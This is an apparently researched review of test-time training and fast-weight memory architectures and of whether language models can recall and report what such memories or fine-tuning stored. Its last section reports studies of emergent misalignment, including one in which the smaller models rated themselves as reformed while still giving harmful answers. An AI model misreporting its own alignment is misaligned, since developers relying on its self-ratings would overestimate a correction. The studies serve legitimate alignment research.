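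This looks like the best design for reporting. Each retrieved vector has its own position, key and value in attention, so the model can single it out and copy from it, much as it copies from a word in its window. If a user asks about her diet, the question can retrieve a vector that contains her allergy, and attention can carry that into the answer. But attention can use only the vectors that the current segment's queries retrieve, and a broad question such as "What do you remember about me?" may retrieve very little. The retrieved vectors also always come directly before the current segment, so their position doesn't show whether their content is a thousand tokens old or a million.

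Memory as a gate (MAG) runs two branches side by side. Attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens, the memory covers the whole text, and a gate combines them:

o = y ⊗ M(x)

where y is attention's output. Behrouz and colleagues allow any nonlinear gate, and in their experiments they also normalise both branches. If ⊗ multiplies entry by entry, the memory can turn up or down what attention has produced, but it adds nothing where attention produced a zero. This suits a tendency, such as leaning away from recipes with nuts, better than a statement of fact. The obstacle is not absolute, since the right factors can turn any vector without zeros into any other vector, and later layers could learn to read the pattern of scaling. Training would have to teach them to do that.

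Memory as a layer (MAL) puts the memory first and feeds its output to attention:

o = attention(M(x))

Attention can then pick up anything the memory supplies. But each position holds a single vector that already blends the current token with the stored past. A residual connection adds the token's own vector back, but into the same sum. Because no position holds only memory, the model may report remembered content as well as MAC does and still struggle to distinguish it from the current input.

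### Long-context results

The Titans models were small, with 170 to 760 million parameters, and were trained on 15 to 30 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Behrouz and colleagues tested how far back the models could retrieve information using needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which hide one item in a long filler text and require the model to find it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the version where the competing models scored lowest.

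| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 78.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory without attention | 90.4 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 98.0 | 90.4 |

The TTT model also trained its memory while reading but retrieved nothing at 16,000 tokens, so gradient steps alone do not guarantee retrieval. The row without attention matters most for the question of access. Besides its fast weights, that model has only short convolutions, which reach only neighbouring tokens, so anything it retrieved from far back must have come through the fast weights. Memory as a context led, which fits the inference about its read path, although memory as a gate did slightly better on another version of the task (98.6% against 97.4%).

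The best-known claim about Titans is that it works beyond two million tokens, but the needle scores stop at 16,000. For much longer documents, Behrouz and colleagues used BABILong, which tests reasoning from facts scattered through filler text. A small memory-as-context model beat both GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3.1 that had about 70 times as many parameters and could search the documents. The comparison is uneven because they fine-tuned the small model for the task but apparently not the large ones.

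*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reported worse results from a much smaller test. A Titans memory-as-context model was trained on 10 to 50 facts until its training loss indicated that it had stored them all, but it then completed at most 40% of them correctly in free form. This is weak evidence about larger models because the model's vectors had only 128 numbers and the paper proposes a rival system that looks facts up in a table.

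### A reimplementation that learned almost nothing new

Behrouz and colleagues had not released the code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) set out to rebuild it from its description in *Titans Revisited*. The description left out important details, including whether the memory-as-context block is a single encoder or a layer to stack many times, and whether predictions should come from the last segment only. It also did not isolate the effect of updating the memory at test time, so the gains might have come from something else.

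The three researchers, at Sapienza University of Rome, trained small models and then removed one component at a time. In the language task, the model fills in masked words in news articles, which it reads in segments of 32 tokens. Removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.51% to 5.23%, while a standard transformer with the same training budget scored 5.58%. All these scores are so low that differences of a fraction of a point are hard to interpret. The effect was larger in film recommendation, where the model ranks films a user may watch next. The score, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the right film, was 0.34 with attention alone and 0.44 with the memory. An established recommender scored slightly higher, at 0.45. In both tasks the memory mainly recovered performance lost by cutting the input into segments.

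Di Nepi and colleagues then froze every weight outside the memory and let only the memory keep learning from news text through its key-value loss. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes it slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen tables, which make the keys and values, no longer fitted the changing memory, and they also list interference and limited capacity as possible causes. The needle tests measure something different, since a memory can hold one document well enough to answer a question about it without turning months of news into better language skills. But the result does show that more training on the inner loss need not help, because that loss rewards only matching a key to a value and doesn't directly reward predicting the right word.

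### Test-time training rewritten as linear attention

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at NVIDIA, found the same gap between inner learning and results. To explain it, they argue in their conference paper *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that these layers do not memorise key-value pairs. They worked mainly with two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT, the one with the reset between texts, updates its fast weights once per large chunk of tokens. Its text version had 760 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. ViTTT classifies images. The researchers also tested a version of LaCT that predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position.

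First they gave trained models extra gradient steps per update. This lowered the inner loss, so the memory fitted its pairs better, but the predictions got worse. Then they replaced gradient descent with gradient ascent in the inner steps, so that each step made the memory's output for a key worse according to the inner loss. They retrained each model from scratch with this change so the slow weights could adapt. In another experiment they read the memory with the key instead of the query.

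| Change to the model | Text: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Query replaced by key | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm, and both helped slightly on text. Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of the model that generates new views, and the two occupied different regions. The layer trains its memory on one kind of vector and reads from it with another, which is odd for a retrieval system.

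Their explanation is a theorem. It applies to any memory whose last layer only multiplies by a matrix, with no added constant:

f(x) = W φ(x)

where φ stands for all the layers before the last. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is the outer product of two vectors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the memory's answer and φ(k). So one gradient step adds g φ(k)ᵀ to W, with

g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f(k)

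Every further token adds another such product. After t tokens, the output for a query is

o_t = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ_{t+1}(q_t)

The layer's output is linear attention over everything it has read, with φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys, gᵢ as the values and φ_{t+1}(q_t) as the query. The subscript on φ marks the state of the hidden layers at that moment, because they also learn during reading. The theorem also covers momentum, which multiplies each value by a sum of the later carry-over factors. In the one-weight example, a constant η of 0.6 would eventually multiply a write by 2.5.

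The loss determines g. LaCT and ViTTT use the loss −vᵀf(k), which gives g = ηv, the plain value. Titans and the TTT layers use squared error, which gives g = 2η(v − f(k)). This is the delta rule's correction, and it depends on what the memory already holds. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) adds that writes are independent of the memory's state only if the memory is a single matrix or the features that feed its last layer stay fixed. In a deeper memory, updates to the hidden layers depend on the current weights under either loss. The theorem therefore uses "linear attention" in a broad sense, in which the keys, values and queries may all depend on the history.

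The rewriting helps explain the anomalies. A model trained with one inner step per update predicts worse when given several because the resulting operation is unfamiliar to it. Gradient ascent only flips the sign of g, and the slow weights can learn to flip it back. When the key replaces the query, the hidden layers may still map the same vector differently before and after an update.

If the theorem describes these layers well, much of their machinery should be unnecessary, so Liu and colleagues removed it from LaCT step by step. Perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93 when only the last layer learned during reading. It stayed between 15.97 and 16.31 as they removed weight normalisation, the hidden layers, the separate learning rates and momentum. Removing orthogonalisation, a step that evens out the strength of an update across directions, then raised perplexity to 16.80. This left plain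 linear attention, which processed about 20 times as many tokens per second as the original layer.

The theorem doesn't cover end-to-end test-time training, in which the inner loop works on the model's actual prediction error instead of matching values to keys. As written, it also leaves out the 2024 TTT layers, which rescale the output of their last matrix. LaCT fits the theorem less exactly than the simplified versions do. It normalises the weights after every update, so the memory is no longer a simple sum of its writes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula also orthogonalises each token's product separately, which gives a different result from orthogonalising the sum.

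They expect the result to hold for Titans but did not test it. *ParaTTT* (2026) partly addresses this with a deep memory that forgets. If the weights at every step are known, the hidden layers perform linear attention with decay, and the last layer follows the delta rule with decay. But the weights at each step depend on all earlier steps, so *ParaTTT* starts from an estimate of them and refines it.

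### The case that it is a memory

The title of the NVIDIA paper reverses that of a 2021 paper, which called linear transformers secretly fast-weight programmers. If linear attention is a fast-weight memory, then proving that test-time training is linear attention hardly shows that test-time training is not a memory. The experiments are still evidence against the view that the inner loop stores key-value pairs faithfully and the query retrieves them. They are much weaker evidence against the view that the weights hold information from the text and that later outputs depend on it.

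Gradient ascent on the dot-product loss reverses each update, so the two pairs that earlier produced a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) now produce the rows (−1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). The query k₁ then returns (−1, −0.6) instead of (1, 0.6). A later layer can remove the minus sign, so the memory holds the same information even though the inner loss is worse.

With squared error, reversing the steps would push the memory further from the right answer each time a fact was repeated. Suppose a one-weight memory starts at zero, the key and value are both 1, and each step is half the error. Ordinary steps shrink the error from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while reversed steps increase it to 1.5 and then to 2.25. Liu and colleagues reversed the steps only in LaCT and ViTTT, which both use the dot-product loss, so their result does not show that Titans would still work with reversed steps.

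A layer could still work as a memory when its query is replaced with the key. The recurrent network that Ba and colleagues built in 2016 searched its memory with the same vector it used as a key. This limits what a model can look up, but if the model predicts text equally well under that limit, perhaps the perplexity test rarely requires more flexible lookup.

The best evidence for memory is the Titans model without attention, which found the hidden item in 80.6% of 16,000-token texts. The theorem does not undermine this result, because linear attention can also retrieve. The evidence conflicts on whether a deep memory helps. Using a single matrix instead did not worsen LaCT's perplexity, but it lowered Titans' score on the long-context test by about seven points. The two groups used different losses, models and amounts of training, so neither result refutes the other. Perplexity, which averages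 over all predictions, may also hide differences that appear when a model must retrieve one particular fact.

### A sum that does not keep its terms

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) makes the usual distinction between conventional recurrent layers, which compress the text into activations, and test-time training, which compresses it into the parameters of an inner learner. For a single matrix with additive writes, both descriptions fit. The sum of the products v kᵀ is called an activation when the layer is described as linear attention and a weight matrix when it is described as test-time training, but the outputs are the same.

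So calling this memory weights or attention does not tell us whether a model has access to its past. The argument that a network cannot report what its weights store, because it never receives them as input, applies equally to the running matrix of linear attention, which people usually count as activations. Calling the layers attention does not show that the model can report what they store, either. Models can quote from their window because softmax attention picks from separate entries, which linear attention does not have.

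More importantly, the memory keeps only the total of the theorem's sum, not the product that each token contributed, which leads to the interference that *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) also describes. A deeper memory has a further problem. It stores an item under the key φᵢ(kᵢ), but its hidden layers have changed by the time a question arrives, so they may turn even an identical vector into a different key. This could be one reason why LaCT did better when only its last layer learned during reading.

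An engineer can keep the full list of keys and values. Liu and colleagues derived a parallel form of the layer that uses this list, and for some variants it ran up to four times as fast as the step-by-step form. But the two forms give the same outputs, as with linear attention, so the list does not help the model itself.

Other designs keep the terms separate in the memory itself. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory with explicit slots. In a test where a model had to find a six-digit number in about 4,000 tokens, researchers working from outside the model traced the retrieved slots back to the tokens that had last written to them. Some slots held the wrong digit, but the model still produced the right number by combining 16 slots. For the model to report a source itself, its read path would have to return the origin of a slot's contents along with the contents.

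A summed memory could carry some of that information too, since the slow weights could learn to write a mark of time or origin into each value, next to the content. But next-token prediction rarely rewards this. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) changes the training objective while keeping each architecture's update rule. During later training, the model has to answer additional questions about what it has read, and the gradients from those questions train the slow weights to build a more useful memory. If some of the questions were about where a fact came from, training would reward storing that as well.

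## December 2025 to 2026: better prediction without recall of details

Key-value binding gives each memory layer its own training task and relies on the outer loop to make that task useful for predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) removed this intermediate task. As its model reads, it takes gradient steps on its next-token prediction loss, the same loss used in ordinary training. The model predicted long books at least as well as a transformer with a full attention cache, but it could hardly ever retrieve a number from text that had left its attention window.

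### Prediction as the inner loop

Continuing to train a language model on the text in front of it is an old idea, known as dynamic evaluation. Tandon and colleagues explain their version with a deliberately poor model, a transformer without attention, which predicts each token from the one before it and has no access to anything earlier. With x_t for the token at position t, its loss is

ℓ_t(W) = −log p(x_t | x_{t−1}; W)

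and after each token it takes the step

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

The weight changes from that pair of tokens affect every later prediction. On sequences of 128 tokens, this model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention, but only when it started from suitable weights. When it started from weights produced by ordinary training, updating them helped only slightly.

Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. The outer loop, a form of meta-learning, treats each training text as if it were a test. It runs the inner loop through the text from the starting weights W₀, records the loss on each token before the model learns from that token, and adjusts W₀ to lower the average loss.

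A step for every token would be slow, and a step that depends on one token can easily go wrong. The full method therefore averages the gradient over a chunk of b tokens, with b = 1K (about a thousand):

W_i = W_{i−1} − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

The weights stay the same within a chunk, so the model uses attention over a sliding window of the last 8K tokens to see the chunk's earlier tokens. A passage enters the weights within about a thousand tokens and stays in the window for about eight thousand. After that, it remains only in the weights.

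Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the transformer's blocks change during reading. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers gave a worse loss than full attention as texts grew longer. Updating the last six matched full attention, and updating twelve did no better.

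The TTT layers and Titans query a separate memory. End-to-end TTT has no such query, because its fast weights belong to ordinary feed-forward layers and act on every vector that passes through the last quarter of the network. In Titans' memory-as-context design, attention can pick out a retrieved vector and copy from it, but in end-to-end TTT no vector holds only what was retrieved from memory. End-to-end TTT is therefore probably better suited to shifting the model's predictions in general than to stating one stored fact.

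Tandon and colleagues compared the two objectives by converting a key-value model into theirs step by step, using 760-million-parameter models and texts of 8K tokens. Key-value binding lowered the loss of the sliding-window transformer from 2.827 to 2.818. Replacing key-value binding with the next-token loss lowered it to 2.806, and their final design reached 2.805. They class Titans as key-value binding, along with *Nested Learning*, a 2025 proposal from the same Google group, whose model is called HOPE. They think the popularity of key-value binding has misled people into believing that test-time training on long texts is about memorising them.

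The model also learns from its own output, taking a gradient step each time that output fills a chunk, as it would with a user's text. Tandon and colleagues had their 3-billion-parameter model continue book passages for 8K tokens, and the resulting text was more predictable to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, than text from a full-attention transformer. Learning from its own output makes it harder for the model to report whether something came from the user or from itself, because the gradient step treats both the same way.

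### Lower loss, lost pass-keys

The main comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on books at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. End-to-end TTT had slightly lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin at every length. Two recurrent models, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse relative to full attention as texts grew longer, even though each also had an 8K window. Because end-to-end TTT uses a constant amount of compute per token, it processed a 128K text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

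Some of that advantage does not come from memory, because it already exists in the first thousand tokens of a text, before the model has taken any gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that fixed weights have to suit every possible continuation, while theirs only have to suit the current chunk because later updates will handle the rest. Updating also lowered the loss by about 0.02 when the window covered the whole text and there was nothing outside it to remember. The comparison across text lengths is better evidence for memory. At 128K, the same transformer with a window and no updating had the worst loss, and updating gave it the best.

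They then gave the 3-billion-parameter models a pass-key test, in which a model reads a long text with a key hidden in it and must give the key at the end. The table shows the share of correct answers next to the share of the text that fits in an 8K window.

| Text length | Share of text in the window | Full attention | Window only | Window with end-to-end TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
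| 16K | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32K | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128K | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

If the pass-key is equally likely to be anywhere in a 128K text, the 8K window contains it in 8K/128K = 0.0625 of cases. The model with fast weights found it in 0.06. At every length, its success rate was about the same as the chance that the pass-key was in the window, and a model without fast weights did about as well. The pattern was the same in two harder versions, which used a number and a long random identifier. At 128K, the model with fast weights scored 0.05 and 0.03 on them, against 0.86 and 0.64 for full attention.

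Models whose memory is updated without the next-token objective also did poorly in the same test at 128K. A key-value TTT model scored 0.01, and Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet each scored 0.07. The Titans memory without attention did find hidden items in texts of 16,000 tokens, so fast weights can retain a detail over some distance. The two tests used different models, training and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

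The loss and the pass-key scores are consistent, because remembering a single detail barely changes the average loss. Predicting a random seven-digit number adds about 16 units to a model's total loss (7 × ln 10). If the number appears a second time in a text of 128,000 tokens and the model remembers it perfectly, the average loss falls by about 0.0001. Tandon and colleagues treat a difference ten times that size as negligible.

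They reply that the method was never meant to recall every detail. They compare it to a person who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but still benefits from having understood it, and write that compression "leaves out seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string". This is reasonable as an account of the method's purpose, but they did not examine the weights for a trace of the pass-key, so the explanation is untested. It also does little to reassure a user who mentions her peanut allergy once in a long conversation about something else, since the allergy would also seem irrelevant to the surrounding text.

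### Three ways for recall to fail

If a model cannot state the allergy when she asks, one of three things may have gone wrong. In a storage failure, the sentence left no lasting trace in the weights, or later text erased it. In an addressing failure, some query would retrieve the allergy from the weights, but her question does not produce that query. The model might complete "I can't eat" with "peanuts" and still answer a question about her diet wrongly. In a reporting failure, the allergy affects the model's behavior, so its recipes leave out nuts, but the model cannot state the allergy. A needle test cannot distinguish these failures because the model gives a wrong answer in all three.

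A small example shows why a storage failure is the most likely explanation for the pass-keys. Suppose a model's only weights are the scores of three words, "6:40", "noon" and "home", and it gives each a probability of one third after the word "at". The gradient step raises the score of the word that came next and lowers the other two. With a chunk of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of 10, a single occurrence of "at 6:40" raises the probability of "6:40" from 33.3% to 33.6%. A hundred occurrences in the same chunk raise it to 57.6%. Because the step averages over the chunk, it favours whatever recurs, such as a topic, a style or a character's name, and a pass-key that appears once hardly moves the weights. A trained model has far more weights and may store rare items better than this, but its updates are averaged in the same way.

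The pass-key may still be stored in the weights even though the question fails to retrieve it, which would be an addressing failure. Tests of this kind usually repeat the words around the hidden item in the question, which should make retrieval easier, but the model may need a closer match. A more sensitive test would check whether the updated model assigns a higher probability to the true pass-key than to a random one. Hinton and Plaut's network recovered pairs that it had seemed to lose, so this test should come before any conclusion that the pass-key is gone. The experiment gives no evidence of a reporting failure, because nobody showed that the pass-key influenced anything else the model did.

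The same experiment does include a fairly clear addressing failure, in a comparison model without fast weights. This model had a full-attention layer after every five sliding-window layers, so one layer in six kept an exact record of the pass-key in its cache. The model found the pass-key in 93% of texts at 16K but in only 21% at 128K, because it could not reliably use the question to locate the record.

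For fast weights, the evidence of addressing failure comes from the small Titans test in *Facts as First Class Objects*. The model could complete at most 40% of the facts it had apparently stored, but when given possible answers to choose from, it picked the right one in 45% to 85% of cases. Seeing the answer gives the memory a better cue, much as people often recognise a name they could not recall. If the higher scores are real, the memory held more than the model could produce unaided.

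They may not all be real. The paper doesn't report how many options the multiple-choice test had, and 45% would be below chance with two options but well above it with four. A low training loss also shows only that the model fits the facts as worded in training, which it can do without being able to answer a differently worded question. The paper also proposes a rival method, which scored 100% on every measure. Before anyone builds on the result, it is worth repeating on a larger model and by researchers who have no rival method.

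In another experiment in *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed 2,000 facts into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long and then answered 20 questions from it. It got 40% right and said that it did not have the information for the other 60%. A model can search a summary in its context window and find that a fact is missing. A fast-weight memory, however, returns some vector for any query, even when it holds no matching item, so the model would have to learn to tell a real match from a chance one.

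Even a text memory can lose details unnoticed if nobody asks about them. In a related test, a simulated conversation contained 20 unusual project requirements, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After three rounds of summarising, 46% of the requirements survived, and the model followed ordinary defaults in place of the rest without any sign that something was missing. The loss changed the model's behaviour, but the model could not have reported it because it no longer had the missing requirements to compare its behaviour with.

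### Writing the next word into the memory

In the earlier TTT layers, a single write could not link a word to the one that came after it. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, a method from ByteDance and Peking University, change the value. They take an existing language model and turn the last matrix of its feed-forward blocks into fast weights. The key z_t is the vector that the block computes just before that matrix. The value v_t comes from the tokens that follow, in the simplest case the vector e for the next token. After each chunk the matrix changes by

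ΔW = η Σ v_t z_tᵀ

This is the additive write of the 1991 fast-weight programmer, on top of weights that already contain the model's general knowledge. When the model reaches a later position n, the write changes the score of a candidate word w by

η Σ (e_w · v_t)(z_t · z_n)

The first factor is large only if w is the word stored at position t, and the second is large when the current position resembles position t. Suppose the text earlier contained "Maria's train leaves at 6:40" and now reaches "Maria's train leaves at" again. The write raises the score of "6:40" if the stored value was the next token, but if it was the current token, the write raises the score of "at", which is useless. Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the vectors for different words are nearly at right angles and that a repeated word produces a similar key.

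The formula also shows how addressing could fail. The memory affects the output when the current position resembles the one where the write happened. The question "When does Maria leave?" ends in different words, so the network has to turn it into a similar key before the stored time can affect the answer.

Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch on 120 billion tokens, in texts of 8K tokens. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks that also supplied the pass-key tests above. The table gives the scores as percentages.

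| Attention | Updating while reading | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | No | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Sliding window | Yes | 28.3 | 26.8 | 7.6 |
| Full | No | 45.8 | 38.1 | 6.6 |
| Full | Yes | 50.0 | 43.8 | 20.0 |

At 8K, updating added 17 points to the sliding-window model and 6 to the full-attention model. Most of the 17 points probably come from text outside the window, so this is some of the better evidence that fast weights can hold usable detail. The updated sliding-window model still scored below a full-attention model with no updating. At 16K, twice the length of the training texts, the sliding-window model's gain from updating shrank to 2.5 points.

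They also added the method to Qwen3-4B, a model with full attention, and trained it further on about 35 billion tokens. At 128K tokens, the model scored 77.0 on RULER, against 74.8 for the same model with the same further training but no updating. Since the attention cache still held the whole text, this gain is weak evidence of what the fast weights could retrieve on their own.

### A stronger write, with the cache still in place

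Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, keep the place of the fast weights but change the value again. They use the vector that the same layer receives at the next position, which already combines the next token with its context. They also change how the model writes a user's prompt. Instead of adding one product per token, their method collects the keys as the columns of a matrix X and the values as the columns of Y, and solves for the change that fits them all at once:

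ΔW = (Y − WX) Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The number λ keeps the change from growing too large. With W and λ at zero, the two overlapping pairs from the worked example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), give the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which returns both values without interference. The software can compute this matrix in one step because it still has the list of keys, but afterwards the network has only the matrix.

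The method raised the average RULER score, over texts of 4K to 32K tokens, on all four released models that the three researchers tried:

| Model | Released model | In-Place TTT, as rerun | Next-position method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

The poor scores for In-Place TTT do not refute Feng and colleagues, because the rerun gave Qwen3-4B 2 billion tokens of further training, against about 35 billion in the original. Further training without any fast weights also lowered the scores of three of the four models. The comparison is better evidence that the value, which is what the model writes, has a large effect on what it can later find. With everything else equal, Ouyang and colleagues tried values that blended the vectors of several neighbouring positions.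 At 16K these scored between 68.9 and 73.3 on Qwen3-4B, while the single next position scored 82.4.

The design makes it unlikely that these gains come from recall from fast weights. All four models keep full attention and their cache, and for long prompts the fit uses at most the last 8,192 tokens. At 32K it leaves out the first three quarters of the text, yet Llama's gain there, 7.5 points, was its largest at any length. Details near the beginning of such a prompt are never written to the fast weights, so the weights are probably helping the model use its cache better. The method seems to correct cases where attention fails to find the right information in the cache.

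A bad write to the fast weights can also cause such failures. When Ouyang and colleagues wrote the prompt into the fast weights with simple products, without the correction for overlapping keys, Llama's average fell from 55.8 to 12.6, even though the complete text was still in its cache. So when a model fails to report something from its window, the text may still be there, and a disturbance in the fast weights may be keeping the model from retrieving it.

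### Recall from a bounded memory in October 2026

*Universal Test-Time Training*, one of two designs from October 2026 that bear more directly on fixed-size memories, lets all layers share one memory. Until then, each memory layer had kept its own fast weights, so no layer could read what another had written. With a shared memory, an early layer can read what a late layer wrote while processing the previous chunk. When the model starts processing a question, its early layers can therefore use what its late layers computed from the text. Blocking these cross-layer reads in trained models made them perform worse.

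With 760 million parameters, the shared version scored 27.9 on RULER, 2.1 points more than a version with separate memories of the same total size. At 124 million parameters it scored 15.5, a gain of 2.6. These scores are averages over four lengths, from 4K to 32K. The shortest fits almost entirely in the model's 4,096-token window, so the averages overstate the memory's contribution. The four fast-weight models with 760 million parameters had losses within 0.005 of one another, but their recall differed. The paper warns that a model can lower its average loss without retrieving any better. It claims to match or beat full attention in loss, but in recall it claims only to lead the models with a fixed-size memory that it tested.

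*ParaTTT* reports that, in models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a deep memory gives better recall than the single-matrix memories of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The tests, SWDE and FDA, require a model to extract specific facts from web pages and regulatory documents. This result favours depth, which had not improved LaCT's perplexity in the NVIDIA experiments. *ParaTTT* claims to be competitive with transformers of the same size in perplexity and in answering questions without examples in the prompt, but does not claim this for recall.

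All of these experiments measure text prediction or the retrieval of an item, so they can reveal storage and addressing failures but not a reporting failure. To find a reporting failure, an experimenter would need to show that a detail changes the model's behaviour and then ask the model about it. The 3-billion-parameter models of Tandon and colleagues would be poor subjects, because they were not trained to follow instructions and might answer badly even about text still in view. But of these methods, theirs is the most comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Its inner loop takes the same kind of gradient step on the same loss, though it starts from weights prepared for the purpose and discards the changes when the text ends.

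## 2024 to 2026: what models say about behaviour trained into their weights

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly trained a habit into a model by ordinary fine-tuning and then asked the model about it. The results are the closest available evidence on whether a model can describe a change to its own weights, but they concern slow weights and so are not direct evidence about fast weights.

### Naming a habit after seeing only examples of it

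In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one. The right answer was always the risky option, but no example labelled it as risky. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the context window, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. The researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a tendency that it learned from examples alone.

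Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on open models, along with two others from the original work. In one, a model learns to write code with security holes and is then asked whether its code is secure. In the other, it learns a game called Make Me Say, in which it must get an unsuspecting partner to say a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. It then has to pick the word from a list of ten or give its dictionary definition.

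The questions supply much of the information. In one, the model is told that developers fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and it only has to give one word for which way. A correct answer is a content report, but it provides no information about the source, because the model has already been told that it was trained and what the training was about.

A single word could also come from a vague leaning, so Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100. A character prefers the option with the higher total

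Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's score on it. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. A bright condo with high ceilings, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, gets 72 − 48 = 24. A dimmer one with low ceilings, scoring 0.5 and 0.1, gets 40 − 6 = 34, and he takes it.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without being shown the attribute weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights each model was using. These matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate context windows, the models were asked to imagine choosing as one of the characters, such as Macbeth, and to state how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 for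 GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want from a condo explains almost none of the result.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights in use, so the models reported much less than they used. Some of what they left out was available to them. When Plunkett and colleagues trained them to report the weights of half the characters correctly, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. That training contained no information about the other half, so the weights must already have held more than the models had been stating. This is a partial reporting failure in slow weights, and practice at reporting reduced it. (Later work trains models to report weight changes in general.)

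The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a preference into a model may, as a side effect, also have disposed it to state that preference. The models were also describing a character named in the prompt, which makes the task closer to recalling facts about Macbeth than to reporting on themselves.

### Self-descriptions after misalignment and its reversal

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used this effect to test whether a model's description of itself changes back when its behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000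 coding tasks with insecure solutions, with three passes through the data. They then fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers or on secure code.

At each stage the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. The researchers asked for these ratings in four ways so that the results would not depend on one method. In one, the model answered an unrelated question and showed its rating by choosing between two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rated misalignment was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the bad examples and 0.19 after the correction. Across 15 models, those that gave more harmful answers generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

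The models' self-ratings match their behaviour less closely after the correction. In the trivia models, the self-rating for harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, nearly back to its original level, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap was in the two smaller sizes, which described themselves as reformed but kept giving harmful answers. The two scales are not quite comparable, because the harmfulness score counts the worst of ten answers to each prompt and the self-rating is an average. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-rating would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

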